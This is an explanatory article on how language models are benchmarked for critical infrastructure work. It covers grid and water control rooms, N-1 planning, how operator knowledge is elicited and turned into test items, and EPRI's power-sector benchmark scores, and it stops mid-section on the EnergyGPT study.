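# Benchmarks for language models on critical infrastructure tasks, and how operator knowledge gets into them

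## Infrastructure operations and the parts of a benchmark

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as electric power, water, telecommunications and transport. Operators are the people who run these systems, usually for a utility or a network company. Researchers have begun to test whether large language models can do parts of the work of operators or the engineers who support them. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. The tests usually take the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A sector benchmark takes its tasks from one industry, and its scores are hard to interpret without some knowledge of the job being tested.

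### The control room and the equipment behind it

A grid operator rarely touches the equipment. A substation may be 200 kilometres away, and operational technology (OT) connects the two. OT is the hardware and software that measure and control physical equipment. Its basic unit, in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is the control loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target and works out a correction, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a circuit breaker) carries it out. Loops repeat on cycles of milliseconds to minutes. People cannot reliably keep up with the fast ones, so operators mostly supervise by choosing the targets, watching the results and stepping in when something departs from plan.

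They do this from a control room. On a grid, pipeline or railway, a central server collects data from each field site at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example. Operators see the readings, alarms and trends on screens and send commands back the same way. In a rail control centre, the data cover trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and operators can send a command to stop a train before it enters a flooded section. Refineries and water treatment works have a similar arrangement within a single site. Some plants, especially chemical and nuclear ones, add a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep this system independent so that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable it.

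NERC, the body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, calls system operators the "airplane pilots of the electricity grids". The comparison is fair because in both jobs automation handles most of the small adjustments and the person matters most when conditions are unusual. Unusual conditions are becoming more common. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024) says that intermittent energy sources, storage, growing demand and extreme weather make it harder for operators to balance a grid. Operators rely partly on tacit knowledge, which skilled people gain from practice and have not written down.

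Failures also spread from one system to another. NIST describes how losing a microwave link could leave a control centre unable to monitor or control part of its grid. A large generating unit might then go offline and a substation lose power. The resulting imbalance could black out a wide area and shut down water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

### Where language models might help

Infrastructure companies have used machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data, for many years. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, covers forecasting and also decision support that would give control-room staff faster recommendations at critical moments. Most of that work has little to do with language, but language models are of interest because these companies hold a great deal of text, such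 as procedures, equipment manuals, shift logs, fault reports and alarm lists.

The least contentious use is answering questions about those documents. An engineer might ask which steps a procedure requires before a transformer is taken out of service, and the model would find the passage and explain it. Summarizing alarms is closer to live operation. A single fault can set off alarms on many pieces of equipment within seconds, and a model might separate the likely cause from its consequences. Models could also prepare studies. Before a line is taken out for maintenance, engineers simulate the grid without it, and a model could set up the cases, run the software and draft the write-up. In the fourth use, the model recommends an action and the operator decides whether to take it.

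Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, find prototypes of both alarm interpreters and study assistants in the research literature, but note that certified operators make the switching decisions in control rooms. Madani, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids*, describe 30 uses, including one that goes beyond advice, in which an operator types "Prioritize power flow to the hospital district during the storm" and the model translates the sentence into control commands. Much of their list describes what models could do, and they call for rigorous testing before anyone connects such a model to a live grid.

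Security agencies are more cautious. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight other US and foreign agencies, uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Field devices form level 0, controllers and supervisory systems fill levels 1 to 3, and the company's business networks make up levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the operational side. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because a model can produce a plausible but false answer and an operator may act on it. False alarms can also distract operators and shut down equipment unnecessarily.

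The same guidance recommends testing any AI system first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on realistic systems outside production, and only after that in production. Most benchmarks come before the first of these steps. They need questions and answers but no equipment, which makes them cheap to run but limits how much they can establish.

### Monitoring, early warning and planning

In an invented example, two identical power lines run side by side from a region with cheap generation to a city. Each line may carry at most 100 megawatts (MW), its rating, and is carrying 60 MW, so the city receives 120 MW. No other line connects the two ends. In this example, neither line may exceed its rating even for a moment, and nothing the operators could do after a failure would take effect in time.

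Monitoring means working out the present state of a system from measurements, alarms and reports. Here both lines are in service and 60 is less than 100, so nothing is over its limit. Even this can take effort in practice, because a meter may be faulty or a breaker's reported position out of date, so the operator has to decide which readings to believe.

Yet the city's supply is at risk. If a tree falls on one line, its 60 MW moves to the other, which then carries 120 MW, 20 MW above its rating. The second line may sag as it heats, or its protective equipment may disconnect it, leaving the city without power. Early warning means recognising that a system is heading for trouble while there is still time to act, in this case while both lines are healthy. It can also depend on trends. In a fictional business case in CISA's guidance, a company wants to detect generator failures 30 days ahead,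 and the evidence would be a slow drift in sensor readings and maintenance records.

Planning means choosing actions or investments that keep a system within its limits. The operators cannot stop the tree from falling, but they can cut the transfer to 100 MW beforehand by generating 20 MW less at the far end and 20 MW more near the city. Each line then carries 50 MW, and the loss of either leaves the other at exactly 100 MW. The 20 MW of local power is more expensive for the city. Given some years and a budget, planners could instead add a third identical line. Each line would then carry 40 MW at the original transfer of 120 MW, and the loss of one would leave 60 MW on each of the other two.

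The requirement that a grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single element is the N-1 rule, where N stands for the full set of elements in service. For *n* identical parallel lines of rating *R*, with no other path between the two ends and the same assumptions as before, the largest transfer that satisfies the rule is

(*n* − 1) × *R*

which gives 100 MW for two lines and 200 MW for three. Half the capacity of a two-line corridor is, in effect, insurance.

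The formula fails when the lines differ or the network has loops. Power then divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties, and losing one line can overload another far away. Engineers identify the lines that would overload by running a power-flow solver once for each failure on a list. The solver is software that computes the voltages and flows of an electrical network from its equations.

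The European Union's rules for transmission grids turn these ideas into named states. A grid is in the normal state if it is within its limits now and would remain so after any failure on the list, taking into account the remedial actions available. It is in the alert state if it is within its limits now but some listed failure would be more than those actions could handle. In the emergency state it has already broken a limit. The two lines at 60 MW each are therefore in the alert state, the falling tree would put them in the emergency state, and the cut to 100 MW returns them to normal. (Where software repeats the check every few minutes, "alert" can appear on a screen as one more present reading, so the boundary between monitoring and early warning is partly a convention.)

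Both extra assumptions in the example matter because the European rules allow remedial actions and brief overloads that do no physical damage. If each line could safely carry 130 MW for fifteen minutes, and operators could shift 20 MW of generation in ten minutes, a transfer of 120 MW would be acceptable and the precautionary cut would waste money.

### What a benchmark consists of

The two lines could be the basis for a small benchmark. An item is one question or task, such as "What is the largest transfer that satisfies the N-1 rule?" The answer key is the answer, or set of answers, that counts as correct, here 100 MW. It holds only under the conditions stated in the item. If the item's author forgets to exclude brief overloads, a good engineer may answer 120 MW for sound reasons and be marked wrong. The same lines can also be used for a monitoring item (is either line over its limit?)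 and an early-warning item (which single failure would cause an overload, and how large?). An author can also leave out the ratings on purpose. The correct response is then abstention, which means declining to answer when the information given is insufficient, and the key has to list it as correct.

The scoring rule turns answers into a number. Multiple choice is the easiest to score, though with four options blind guessing earns 25 per cent. Numerical answers need a tolerance. Free text needs a grader, either a person or a second language model, called a model judge, which can itself be wrong. The choice of rule matters a great deal for warnings, because real danger is rare. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a genuine threat. A model that always answers "all clear" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but misses every threat. Another model might catch every threat and raise a false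 alarm on only 1 per cent of the safe checks, but its users would still get about ten false alarms for each true one. In its guidance, CISA tells infrastructure owners to find out how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

Testers also decide which tools the model may use, such as document search, code execution or a power-flow solver. Without tools, the model has only its training and the text of the item. A model that takes several steps and calls tools to finish a task is called an agent. A solver does not help with the two-line item, which takes only mental arithmetic. On a network with a thousand substations, nobody would attempt the calculation by hand, so an item that allows a solver tests whether the model sets up the right case and reads the output correctly. Scores with and without tools are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

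A human baseline is the score of people who take the same test. A model's score of 80 per cent is much more impressive if experienced operators average 75 than if they average 99. The baseline also depends on who the people were, how long they had and whether they could consult their manuals, as they would at work.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model that correctly answers the question about two parallel lines may know a textbook rule and still miss the same danger among several hundred alarms. Contamination is the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, which lets the model score well by recall. Parallel lines are a common classroom example, so a tester who suspected contamination might change the lines' ratings and check whether the answer changed accordingly.

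Infrastructure benchmarks differ most in where their items come from. Some use items written from scratch, like those specialists wrote for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) benchmark. Others draw on existing examinations, rules or records, or have the model work on a simulated network or plant.

| Kind of test | Source of the items | Who or what supplies the answer key | Capability tested |
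|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written questions | Specialists in the sector | The writers and their reviewers | Mostly the knowledge behind all three |
| Licensing examinations | Papers meant for human candidates | The examining body | The same knowledge, with some monitoring and planning |
| Fault-rule questions | Engineers' rules that link sensor readings to equipment faults | The rules themselves | Monitoring, some early warning |
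| Operating records | Past measurements, alarms and incident reports | Later events, or engineers' labels | Monitoring and early warning |
| Grid studies | Network models with a task attached | A power-flow solver or an expert's worked answer | Planning |
| Simulators and utility pilots | A simulated system, or real work at a company | The simulated outcome, or the judgement of staff | Potentially all three |

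## What operators know and how it can be turned into test items

A benchmark that tests an operator's judgement needs an answer key, but manuals often lack the knowledge needed to write one. Long before language models existed, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were collecting this knowledge by watching operators at work and interviewing them about past incidents. Their findings can inform what a good test item should contain, and they help explain why good items are expensive to produce.

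### How operators monitor a plant

Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, notes a common assumption that nuclear control room operators mainly have to stay alert during normal operation until something changes. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants to see what the work involves. One plant had an older control room with almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other was newer and slightly more computerised.

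In both cases, readings and alarms changed for many reasons, most of them unimportant. The operators' main difficulty was working out which changes mattered and following those up, rather than spotting a faint abnormal sign. Roth concludes that monitoring is closer to problem-solving than to keeping watch.

The operators coped partly by changing what the control room showed them. They made important information stand out, reduced meaningless changes, created information that the designers had not provided and used the equipment to remind themselves of things. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For instance, an operator filling a tank might set a temporary alarm just above the present level and do other work until it sounds. Operators in both control rooms used these strategies, which suggests that the strategies come from the job more than from any particular set of displays.

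The same research programme later studied a third plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that eleven operators, observed for about 88 hours in total, actively regulated their workload to keep it manageable. The computerised control room also required them to know more about the interface. Three nuclear plants are a small sample, and a grid or telecom control room may work at a different pace.

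Still, the findings show a weakness in the most natural way to write an item. If the writer describes one odd reading in a paragraph and asks what is wrong, the writer has already done the hardest part of monitoring, which is picking out that reading. A more realistic item would place the reading among irrelevant alarms. Even then, a fixed text cannot show whether a model would look for the information on its own.

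### Work as written and work as done

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, take the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not explain how. Some of what operators know is like this, but much of it is unwritten for more ordinary reasons. Perhaps nobody asked, or whoever wrote the procedure thought the point too local or too irregular to include. A patient interviewer can recover most of what nobody asked about, but only fragments of what the operator cannot put into words.

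*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable to her, but it worked only from her window, and no organisation would put it in a formal procedure. Hoffman adds that engineers in process control often bend rules and depart from procedures to get their jobs done. Human-factors researchers therefore distinguish work as written in the procedures from work as done.

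Better procedures would narrow the gap but could not close it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so companies expect operators to fill in the rest. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (2018) deals with the extreme case, nuclear emergencies in which several faults interact and written procedures may not be enough to guide operators to a safe shutdown.

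An answer key that follows the written procedure may mark an experienced operator's answer wrong, but one that follows practice may reward a model for breaking a rule that exists for good reason. A sensible compromise is to be lenient about unwritten ways of noticing things and strict about unwritten ways of acting. Counting floors in the fog harms nobody, but bypassing a safety device because "everyone does it" can, and a model has no authority to make that choice.

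Operating practice also changes over time, and experts' own knowledge can fade. Bainbridge describes how operators lose skill when automation takes over the routine part of their job. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but without practice gradually starts to overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator does. Diagnostic knowledge weakens too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they build up this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the result. Yet operators have to take over from the automatic system when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work. Most of those operators have since retired, so an author who wants test items on manual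 recovery may struggle to find anyone who has done it outside a simulator.

Her paper also helps explain why short items are unfair to people. Operators keep a running mental picture of what the process has been doing and what they expect it to do next. Manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build that picture. An expert taking a written test doesn't get this time, so a human baseline measured that way may understate how well the same person performs at work.

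### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview technique for recovering this kind of knowledge. Klein and his colleagues developed it with fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire, and then used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others. Klein and MacGregor explain that it concentrates on unusual incidents because people handle routine cases so automatically that they have little to report. In a wholly unfamiliar case, an expert is in effect a novice, so the interviewer learns how the person reasons but little about the job. Interviewers therefore look for incidents between these extremes that ended well only because somebody had experience.

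The interviewer first chooses such an incident, usually from the previous three months, although Klein and MacGregor found that memories of vivid incidents seemed good even after a year or more. Mistakes are also useful. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a US health agency's guide to the older method from which this one grew, recommends interviewing whoever made the main decisions. That person tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible.

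Next, the interviewer and interviewee build a timeline of what happened, how long each event lasted and what information was available at the time. AHRQ recommends recording thoughts and perceptions alongside physical events such as alarms. Interviewees often draw a map as well. In a shortened version of the method, Hoffman has interviewees correct the timeline before the detailed questions start.

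The interviewer then marks the decision points, which are moments when somebody could have acted differently, even if the operator didn't notice a choice at the time. For each one, the interviewer asks which cues shaped the operator's view of the situation, what the operator was trying to achieve and what information was missing. In one firefighting interview, an important cue was the colour of the smoke, which indicated how hot the fire was.

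When interviewers ask experts which options they rejected, the experts rarely report having compared any. One commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He first thought of the usual harness, but pictured the rescue and saw that it would fail. He then considered and rejected another piece of standard equipment, and settled on a ladder belt after imagining the whole operation. He never weighed the three against one another. Klein and MacGregor call this recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognises a situation as typical of some kind, thinks of the typical response, and considers another option only if that one looks unworkable. Interviewers therefore also ask about options that other people might have chosen, and why those would have been worse.

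In the last group of questions, the interviewer asks how a less experienced officer might have behaved and where mistakes are most likely. This may be the most valuable part of the interview for a benchmark author, because the answers describe errors that a reasonable but inexperienced person would make, which are hard for the author to invent alone.

In one use of the method, interviews with paramedics produced a list of the cues by which they recognised heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. The method's reliability is hard to judge. Interviewers lack the control they would have in a laboratory, and Klein and MacGregor describe the analysis of decision points as "largely inferential". Two analysts might divide the same transcript differently, and the same operator might tell a different story six months later. Researchers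 who use the method still consider its reliability and validity open questions.

Recall introduces its own errors. Operators remember vivid and recent events most easily, so a benchmark built on remembered incidents will contain too many dramatic ones. When asked why they made a decision, they may construct reasons that played no part in it. People also tend to overestimate the completeness of a list that someone else wrote, so a standard set of questions can leave a gap that neither the interviewer nor the interviewee notices. Interviewers mainly guard against these errors by checking their notes against recordings and taking the interviewee through the incident more than once. The second method has made eyewitness testimony more accurate.

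Infrastructure control systems record the times of readings, alarms and commands, so an analyst can compare the operator's timeline with the data, a check that firegrounds lack. The data will not show what the operator noticed, though. Getting a time wrong by a minute does little harm to a test item as long as the physical situation makes sense. Misremembering which cue prompted the decision is more serious, because answers may then get credit for the wrong reasoning.

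### From an incident to an item

The following incident is invented. A water utility supplies a town from a tank that has a floor area of 200 square metres and overflows at a depth of 4 metres. If the level falls to 1.5 metres, an automatic trip stops the supply pumps to keep them from running dry. At 02:00 the screen shows 3.0 metres, with 300 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 300 flowing out. The operator switches from Pump 1 to Pump 2, which raises the outflow to 360. By 02:02 the screen shows 2.4 metres, and the low-level alarm, set at 2.5 metres, is sounding. By 02:22 the screen shows 2.3 metres.

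The operator did not believe the sudden drop in the water level on the screen. At first she could tell the interviewer only that it "looked wrong". When he asked about cues, she explained that Pump 2 always caused this. The level sensor measures pressure on the branch pipe that feeds Pump 2. When that pump runs, the moving water lowers the pressure at the sensor, so the screen shows too little water. Everyone on the night shift knew about it. One question in Hoffman's interview templates is designed to bring out such stories by asking about times when the operator's judgement differed from what the equipment indicated.

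The arithmetic supports her judgement. A fall of 0.6 metres over 200 square metres is 120 cubic metres of water. Losing that in two minutes would take an outflow of 3,600 cubic metres an hour, ten times the measured rate. The slow fall afterwards was real, because outflow exceeded inflow by 60 cubic metres an hour, which lowers the level by 0.1 metres in twenty minutes. The true depth at 02:22 was therefore about 2.9 metres. She asked a colleague to read the float gauge on the side of the tank and changed nothing until he called back.

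She said a newcomer would have opened the emergency fill valve and left it open until the screen showed the usual 3.5 metres. With Pump 2 still running, the true depth at that reading is 4.1 metres, so the tank would already be overflowing.

An author could turn her account into this item:

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | The tank's dimensions, settings, readings and flows; a few unrelated alarms; a note that the operator may switch pumps and send staff to the tank but may not alter the trip |
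| Task | Explain what is probably happening and what the operator should do next |
| Cues the answer should use | The drop began when the pumps changed; it was too fast for the measured flows; the later fall matches them |
| Acceptable answers | Have someone read the float gauge before changing anything; return briefly to Pump 1 and see whether the reading recovers; if neither is possible, leave the settings alone and call the supervisor |
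| Dangerous answers | Bypass the low-level trip; fill the tank until the screen shows 3.5 metres; silence the alarm and assume without checking that the level is fine |

Waiting for a colleague's reading is acceptable because, even if the screen were right, the level would take more than two and a half hours to fall from 2.3 metres to the trip level. If the fall took only ten minutes, the same answer might belong on the list of dangerous answers.

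The separate lists matter for scoring. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to advice about a chemical reactor and a distillation column. It scores a model's diagnosis separately from the action the model proposes. The action must pass a series of checks on the evidence behind it, the model's authority, the plant's procedures and the likely physical result. An action that fails any check is excluded from the ranking, however good the rest of the response is. Verifying, holding and escalating all count as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, and in one distillation case escalation is the required answer. People still have to write these judgements into a profile of each plant. Under such a scheme, a model that correctly blamed Pump 2 but advised bypassing the trip would get credit for the diagnosis and fail on the action.

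Suppose the author wants something easier to mark and asks whether the drop was most likely caused by a leak, a burst main, a sudden rise in demand or the effect of Pump 2 on the sensor. The model no longer has to identify the pump as a possible cause, and it can reach the right option by elimination, without doing the arithmetic. The question also leaves out what action to take. Offering four actions instead would be little better, because "check the gauge first" looks prudent beside three reckless alternatives, and a model that generally favours caution would choose it without understanding the tank. Only one of the acceptable actions could be listed, and the scoring would treat a dangerous choice like any other mistake. Experts also don't decide this way, since the commander on the overpass had no list to choose from.

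Klein and MacGregor describe an older research technique that resembles an open-ended item. The researcher writes a scenario, removes the diagnosis or one of the cues, and asks the expert to supply it. They warn that scenario writers tend to simplify and leave out important qualifying details. In the tank example, a writer would be most likely to leave out the authority note and the distance to the trip.

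A second version of the item would make it harder to pass by habit. Suppose the pumps and flows stay the same, but the displayed level falls by 0.6 metres over the forty minutes after the pump change has settled. The known flows account for only 0.2 metres. The other 0.4 metres represent 80 cubic metres of missing water, perhaps lost through a leak, so the operator should take the reading seriously. A model that has only learned to distrust sensors would pass the original item and fail this one.

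### Knowledge that belongs to one site

Pump 2's usual behavior is specific to one pumping station. Neither a model nor an excellent operator from the next county could have learned it from public text. The item's author has to decide whether to include it in the context.

If a maintenance note in the context mentions the habit, the item tests whether the model can connect the note with the alarm, which is a realistic task for a model with access to a company's documents. Without the note, the item tests whether the model can infer from the timing and the flows that the sensor is suspect. The answer key should then accept that conclusion even if the model never identifies the pump as the cause, because requiring the cause would test only whether the model guesses the way the plant's staff do.

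Site-specific facts are useful in test items because they are unlikely to be in the training data, but they also limit what a score can show. A model that does well on fifty incidents from one water company has shown that it can use that company's notes, and it may do worse at a company with poorer notes.

### Where the items come from

Most benchmark authors start with documents because they are cheaper than interviews. The ratings below will vary from company to company.

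| Source | Cost | Coverage | Closeness to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | High, with hours of expert time for each incident | Narrow and weighted towards memorable events | Very close, including cues and likely mistakes, but subject to errors of recall |
| Procedures | Low | Broad for situations that somebody foresaw | Work as written |
| Incident reports | Moderate, because someone must reconstruct what people knew at the time | Mostly events serious enough to report | Good on the sequence of events, weaker on what operators noticed |
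| Work orders | Low to moderate, because entries are terse | Broad for equipment faults | Close to maintenance, further from control-room decisions |
| Shift logs | Moderate, because of abbreviations and missing context | Ordinary shifts as well as bad ones | Close, but limited to what people chose to write down |
| Textbooks | Low | Broad on principles, with almost nothing on particular sites | Distant, and the likeliest to be in training data |

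Fault rules written by engineers are another source, and they put some practical knowledge into a form that software can read. DiagnosticIQ generates its questions from such rules. Confidentiality rules often restrict the use of incident reports and logs.

The sources work best together. Hoffman recommends studying documents before interviewing anyone, and recalls a project on aerial photographs where it would have made no sense to use an expert's time to ask "What is limestone?" For the tank, an author could find the trip setting in the procedures and repeated complaints about the level sensor in the work orders. The interview could then focus on why the operator waited.

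*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much test material a large company's documents and operating data can yield. The team at ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, produced 17,442 knowledge questions from 1.52 terabytes of standards, manuals, expert checklists, field cases and other material. Language models wrote most of the questions from the text, following templates and maps of how concepts relate. For fault questions, the wrong options came from similar faults with different causes, so that each option was technically plausible.

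Another 5,236 items came from live commercial networks. Software agents worked on actual network problems while the researchers recorded each step. The researchers kept a case only if performance then improved by a statistically significant amount and no alarm went off. Senior engineers corrected the reasoning. Eight leading models scored above 90 per cent on tasks such as recognising what an engineer was asking for, but only about 30 per cent on producing a solution, a weakness that questions about documents alone would not have revealed.

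Testing each solution on a live network is a strong check that it works. However, this would tend to exclude cases where the right decision was to leave the network alone, because they produce no improvement. And because a software agent produced the initial reasoning, the engineers' corrections may not reveal the cues they would have used themselves.

A language model could also carry out the interviews, since the questions are fairly standard and the transcripts are long and tedious to code. But "why" questions would still be a problem, and might become a worse one, because a model can easily suggest a plausible reason that a tired operator would agree with. A cautious design would limit the model's questions to what happened and in what order, bar it from suggesting explanations, and have a person check the finished item against the recording.

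### Scarce experts and honest disagreement

The best people to interview are often the hardest to recruit. Klein and MacGregor note that senior staff may be too busy, while junior staff have time and are easier to spare. Some excellent operators dislike talking about their work. Rank and years of service are unreliable guides to skill, and Hoffman suggests combining career history with measured performance and the opinion of colleagues. He distinguishes a journeyman, who can do a day's work unsupervised, from an expert, who can also deal with rare and difficult cases. A benchmark author who recruits only journeymen may get an answer key that is sound for routine items but poor for the incidents that matter most.

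If each incident takes a two-hour interview and an hour from each of two reviewers, 200 incidents need 800 hours of expert time, or twenty working weeks for one person. That is a lot for a control room that is already short of staff. Specialists can save time by writing questions directly, as they did for the EPRI benchmark, but without an interview, nobody draws out the knowledge they would not think to write down. Changing a cue or a time limit, as in the second version of the tank item, produces more items from each interview.

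Experts may also disagree for good reasons. One operator might return to Pump 1 to test the sensor, while another might refuse because every start strains the motor and someone can read the float gauge in ten minutes. An answer key that lists only one of these answers measures agreement with the operator who was interviewed. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may, for professional reasons, be unwilling to contradict one another, so a meeting can produce a consensus that no one fully agrees with. Collecting their answers separately before discussion reduces this problem.

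Some disagreements disappear once the author finds the missing condition. The operator who would switch pumps may be assuming that the motor has had an hour to cool, and the author can settle that by adding a sentence to the context. If reviewers still disagree, the answer key can accept any answer that a qualified reviewer defends and no reviewer considers dangerous. If one reviewer defends an answer that another considers dangerous, the author should narrow the scenario or drop the item, even though a utility may most want to test a model on the cases that divide good operators.

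## Question sets written by power-sector experts

EPRI, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for utilities, had 94 experts write the questions for its electric power benchmark. The models it tested did well on multiple-choice questions and much worse when they had to write their own answers. The size of the drop is hard to determine because it depends on which questions have their options removed and how strictly graders mark the answers.

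### How EPRI built its benchmark

The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities in the United States, describes a set of more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics. Power-sector experts drew them from public sources, including the Electric Power Research Institute's own reports. Because the sources are public, the set probably contains little of the site-specific knowledge that interviews bring out. The experts' own experience comes in mainly through their choice of questions and plausible wrong answers.

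EPRI's power-sector benchmark has three phases. In phase 1, models answer multiple-choice questions from memory. In phase 2, they answer the same questions but may search the web. Phase 3 removes the options and asks for a short written answer. According to EPRI's *Benchmarking AI for the Power Sector* (2025), experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and every model was tested under the same automated conditions. The scoring runs on Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and experts can review higher-stakes items and borderline cases, according to the EPRI Journal.

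A model can give different answers to the same question, so EPRI runs each phase three times per model and reports the median with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The score also depends on which questions the experts happened to write. For a score of 88 per cent on 2,100 equally weighted questions, this alone gives a margin of about 1.4 points either way. The margin is much wider for a single topic, because the 35 topics have only about 60 questions each. A score of 80 per cent on 60 questions could be ten points too high or too low.

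EPRI also weights the questions by difficulty. Easy ones, at the level of an early-career engineer, count once. Medium ones, for experienced engineers, count twice, and hard ones, for specialists, count three times. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each, and Model A answers 90, 80 and 60 per cent of them correctly. Its plain mean is 76.7 per cent, but its weighted score is

(1 × 90 + 2 × 80 + 3 × 60) / 6 = 71.7 per cent

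because the hard questions make up a third of the test and half of the score. Now suppose Model B scores 75, 75 and 70. Its plain mean is lower, at 73.3 per cent, but its weighted score of 72.5 puts it ahead of Model A. A utility that wants help with routine queries might still prefer Model A.

The weights reflect how senior a person would need to be to answer, not how much harm a wrong answer would do. An easy question about making a line safe before anyone touches it would count a third as much as an obscure one about tariff design.

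### The first round of results

Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) give scores for models that were current in late 2025. In phase 1, nine models scored between 76 and 86 per cent. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared first place, and OpenAI's open-weight model, which a utility can run on its own computers, came last. Another open-weight model, Llama 4, reached 80. A second chart follows four models through all three phases, with difficulty weights applied:

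| Model | Phase 1: multiple choice | Phase 2: multiple choice with web search | Phase 3: open-ended with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% |

Three models appear in both charts, and their phase 1 scores are one or two points higher in the second. EPRI does not explain this on the slides. If the first chart is unweighted, the difference is odd, because giving hard questions extra weight should lower a score. Perhaps the hard multiple-choice questions were no harder for these models than the easy ones, or the charts come from different runs.

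Web search made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained four points, two models gained one and Grok 4 gained nothing. In its December summary, EPRI put the benefit at 2 to 4 per cent and warned that a search can return irrelevant or misleading material. Curiously, all four models scored 88 with search. Some of the remaining answers may be in documents that a web search does not reach, and some questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

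Scores fell by 21 to 36 points from phase 2 to phase 3. The average fall was 26.5 points, which fits the 27-point drop EPRI announced in December. On expert-level questions alone, EPRI gives a range of 46 to 71 per cent for the top models. Behr (2025), in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge*, reports 63 per cent for GPT-5 on the hardest open-ended questions and 46 to 59 per cent for four other models. Both accounts put the lowest score at 46 per cent, but EPRI's highest score is 8 points above Behr's.

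A score of 63 per cent is less clearly a failure than Behr's headline suggests, because EPRI's summaries of the round give no human baseline. Few engineers know all 35 topics well, and a specialist in protective relays might do badly on questions about hydroelectric dams. A model could therefore beat any single engineer across the whole set and still be wrong too often to be relied on unchecked.

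EPRI has since moved its results to WattWorks, a website it updates as it tests newer models. The site's main page, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, has an interactive chart that compares models by topic and difficulty, with and without web search. The page's written findings no longer include percentages, but as in the first round, accuracy drops on expert-level questions and on short written answers, and web search helps slightly. The late-2025 percentages are for models that their makers have since replaced.

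### Why scores fall when the options go

The fall in EPRI's scores may not come from the change of format alone. The American Public Power Association reported that EPRI asked "the same questions" in open-ended form, but EPRI later described phase 3 as a rewording of only "a subset of questions". If that subset was harder than the rest, some of the fall is due to its content. For example, a model might score 88 per cent on the full multiple-choice set, 78 on the multiple-choice versions of the subset, and 63 on the open-ended versions. Ten of the 25 points would then come from harder questions and 15 from the change of format. The multiple-choice scores for the subset alone would show how much each contributed.

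If the subset had 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 63 per cent would be nearly seven points. The order of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude in phase 3 would then mean very little, though Grok 4's lower score would still stand out.

Blind guessing explains only a small part of the fall. With four options, a model that knows 84 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 88. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, it needs to know only 76 per cent to get the same score, which is still well above the 52 to 67 per cent in phase 3. The rest of the fall may come from differences in content, from the model recognising answers it would not have produced, or from good answers that the key does not cover, which is a fault in the test.

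A smaller test shows that the question format can even change which model looks best. In *Towards EnergyGPT*, Chebbi and Kolade (2025) compiled 476 general energy questions, some written by hand and others adapted from public-domain sources. The set has 100 true-or-false statements, 233 multiple-choice questions and 143 open-ended ones. They used it to test whether further training on energy texts had improved Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained one version in full and another with LoRA, a method that needs less computation and here adjusted only about 0.13 per cent as many parameters.

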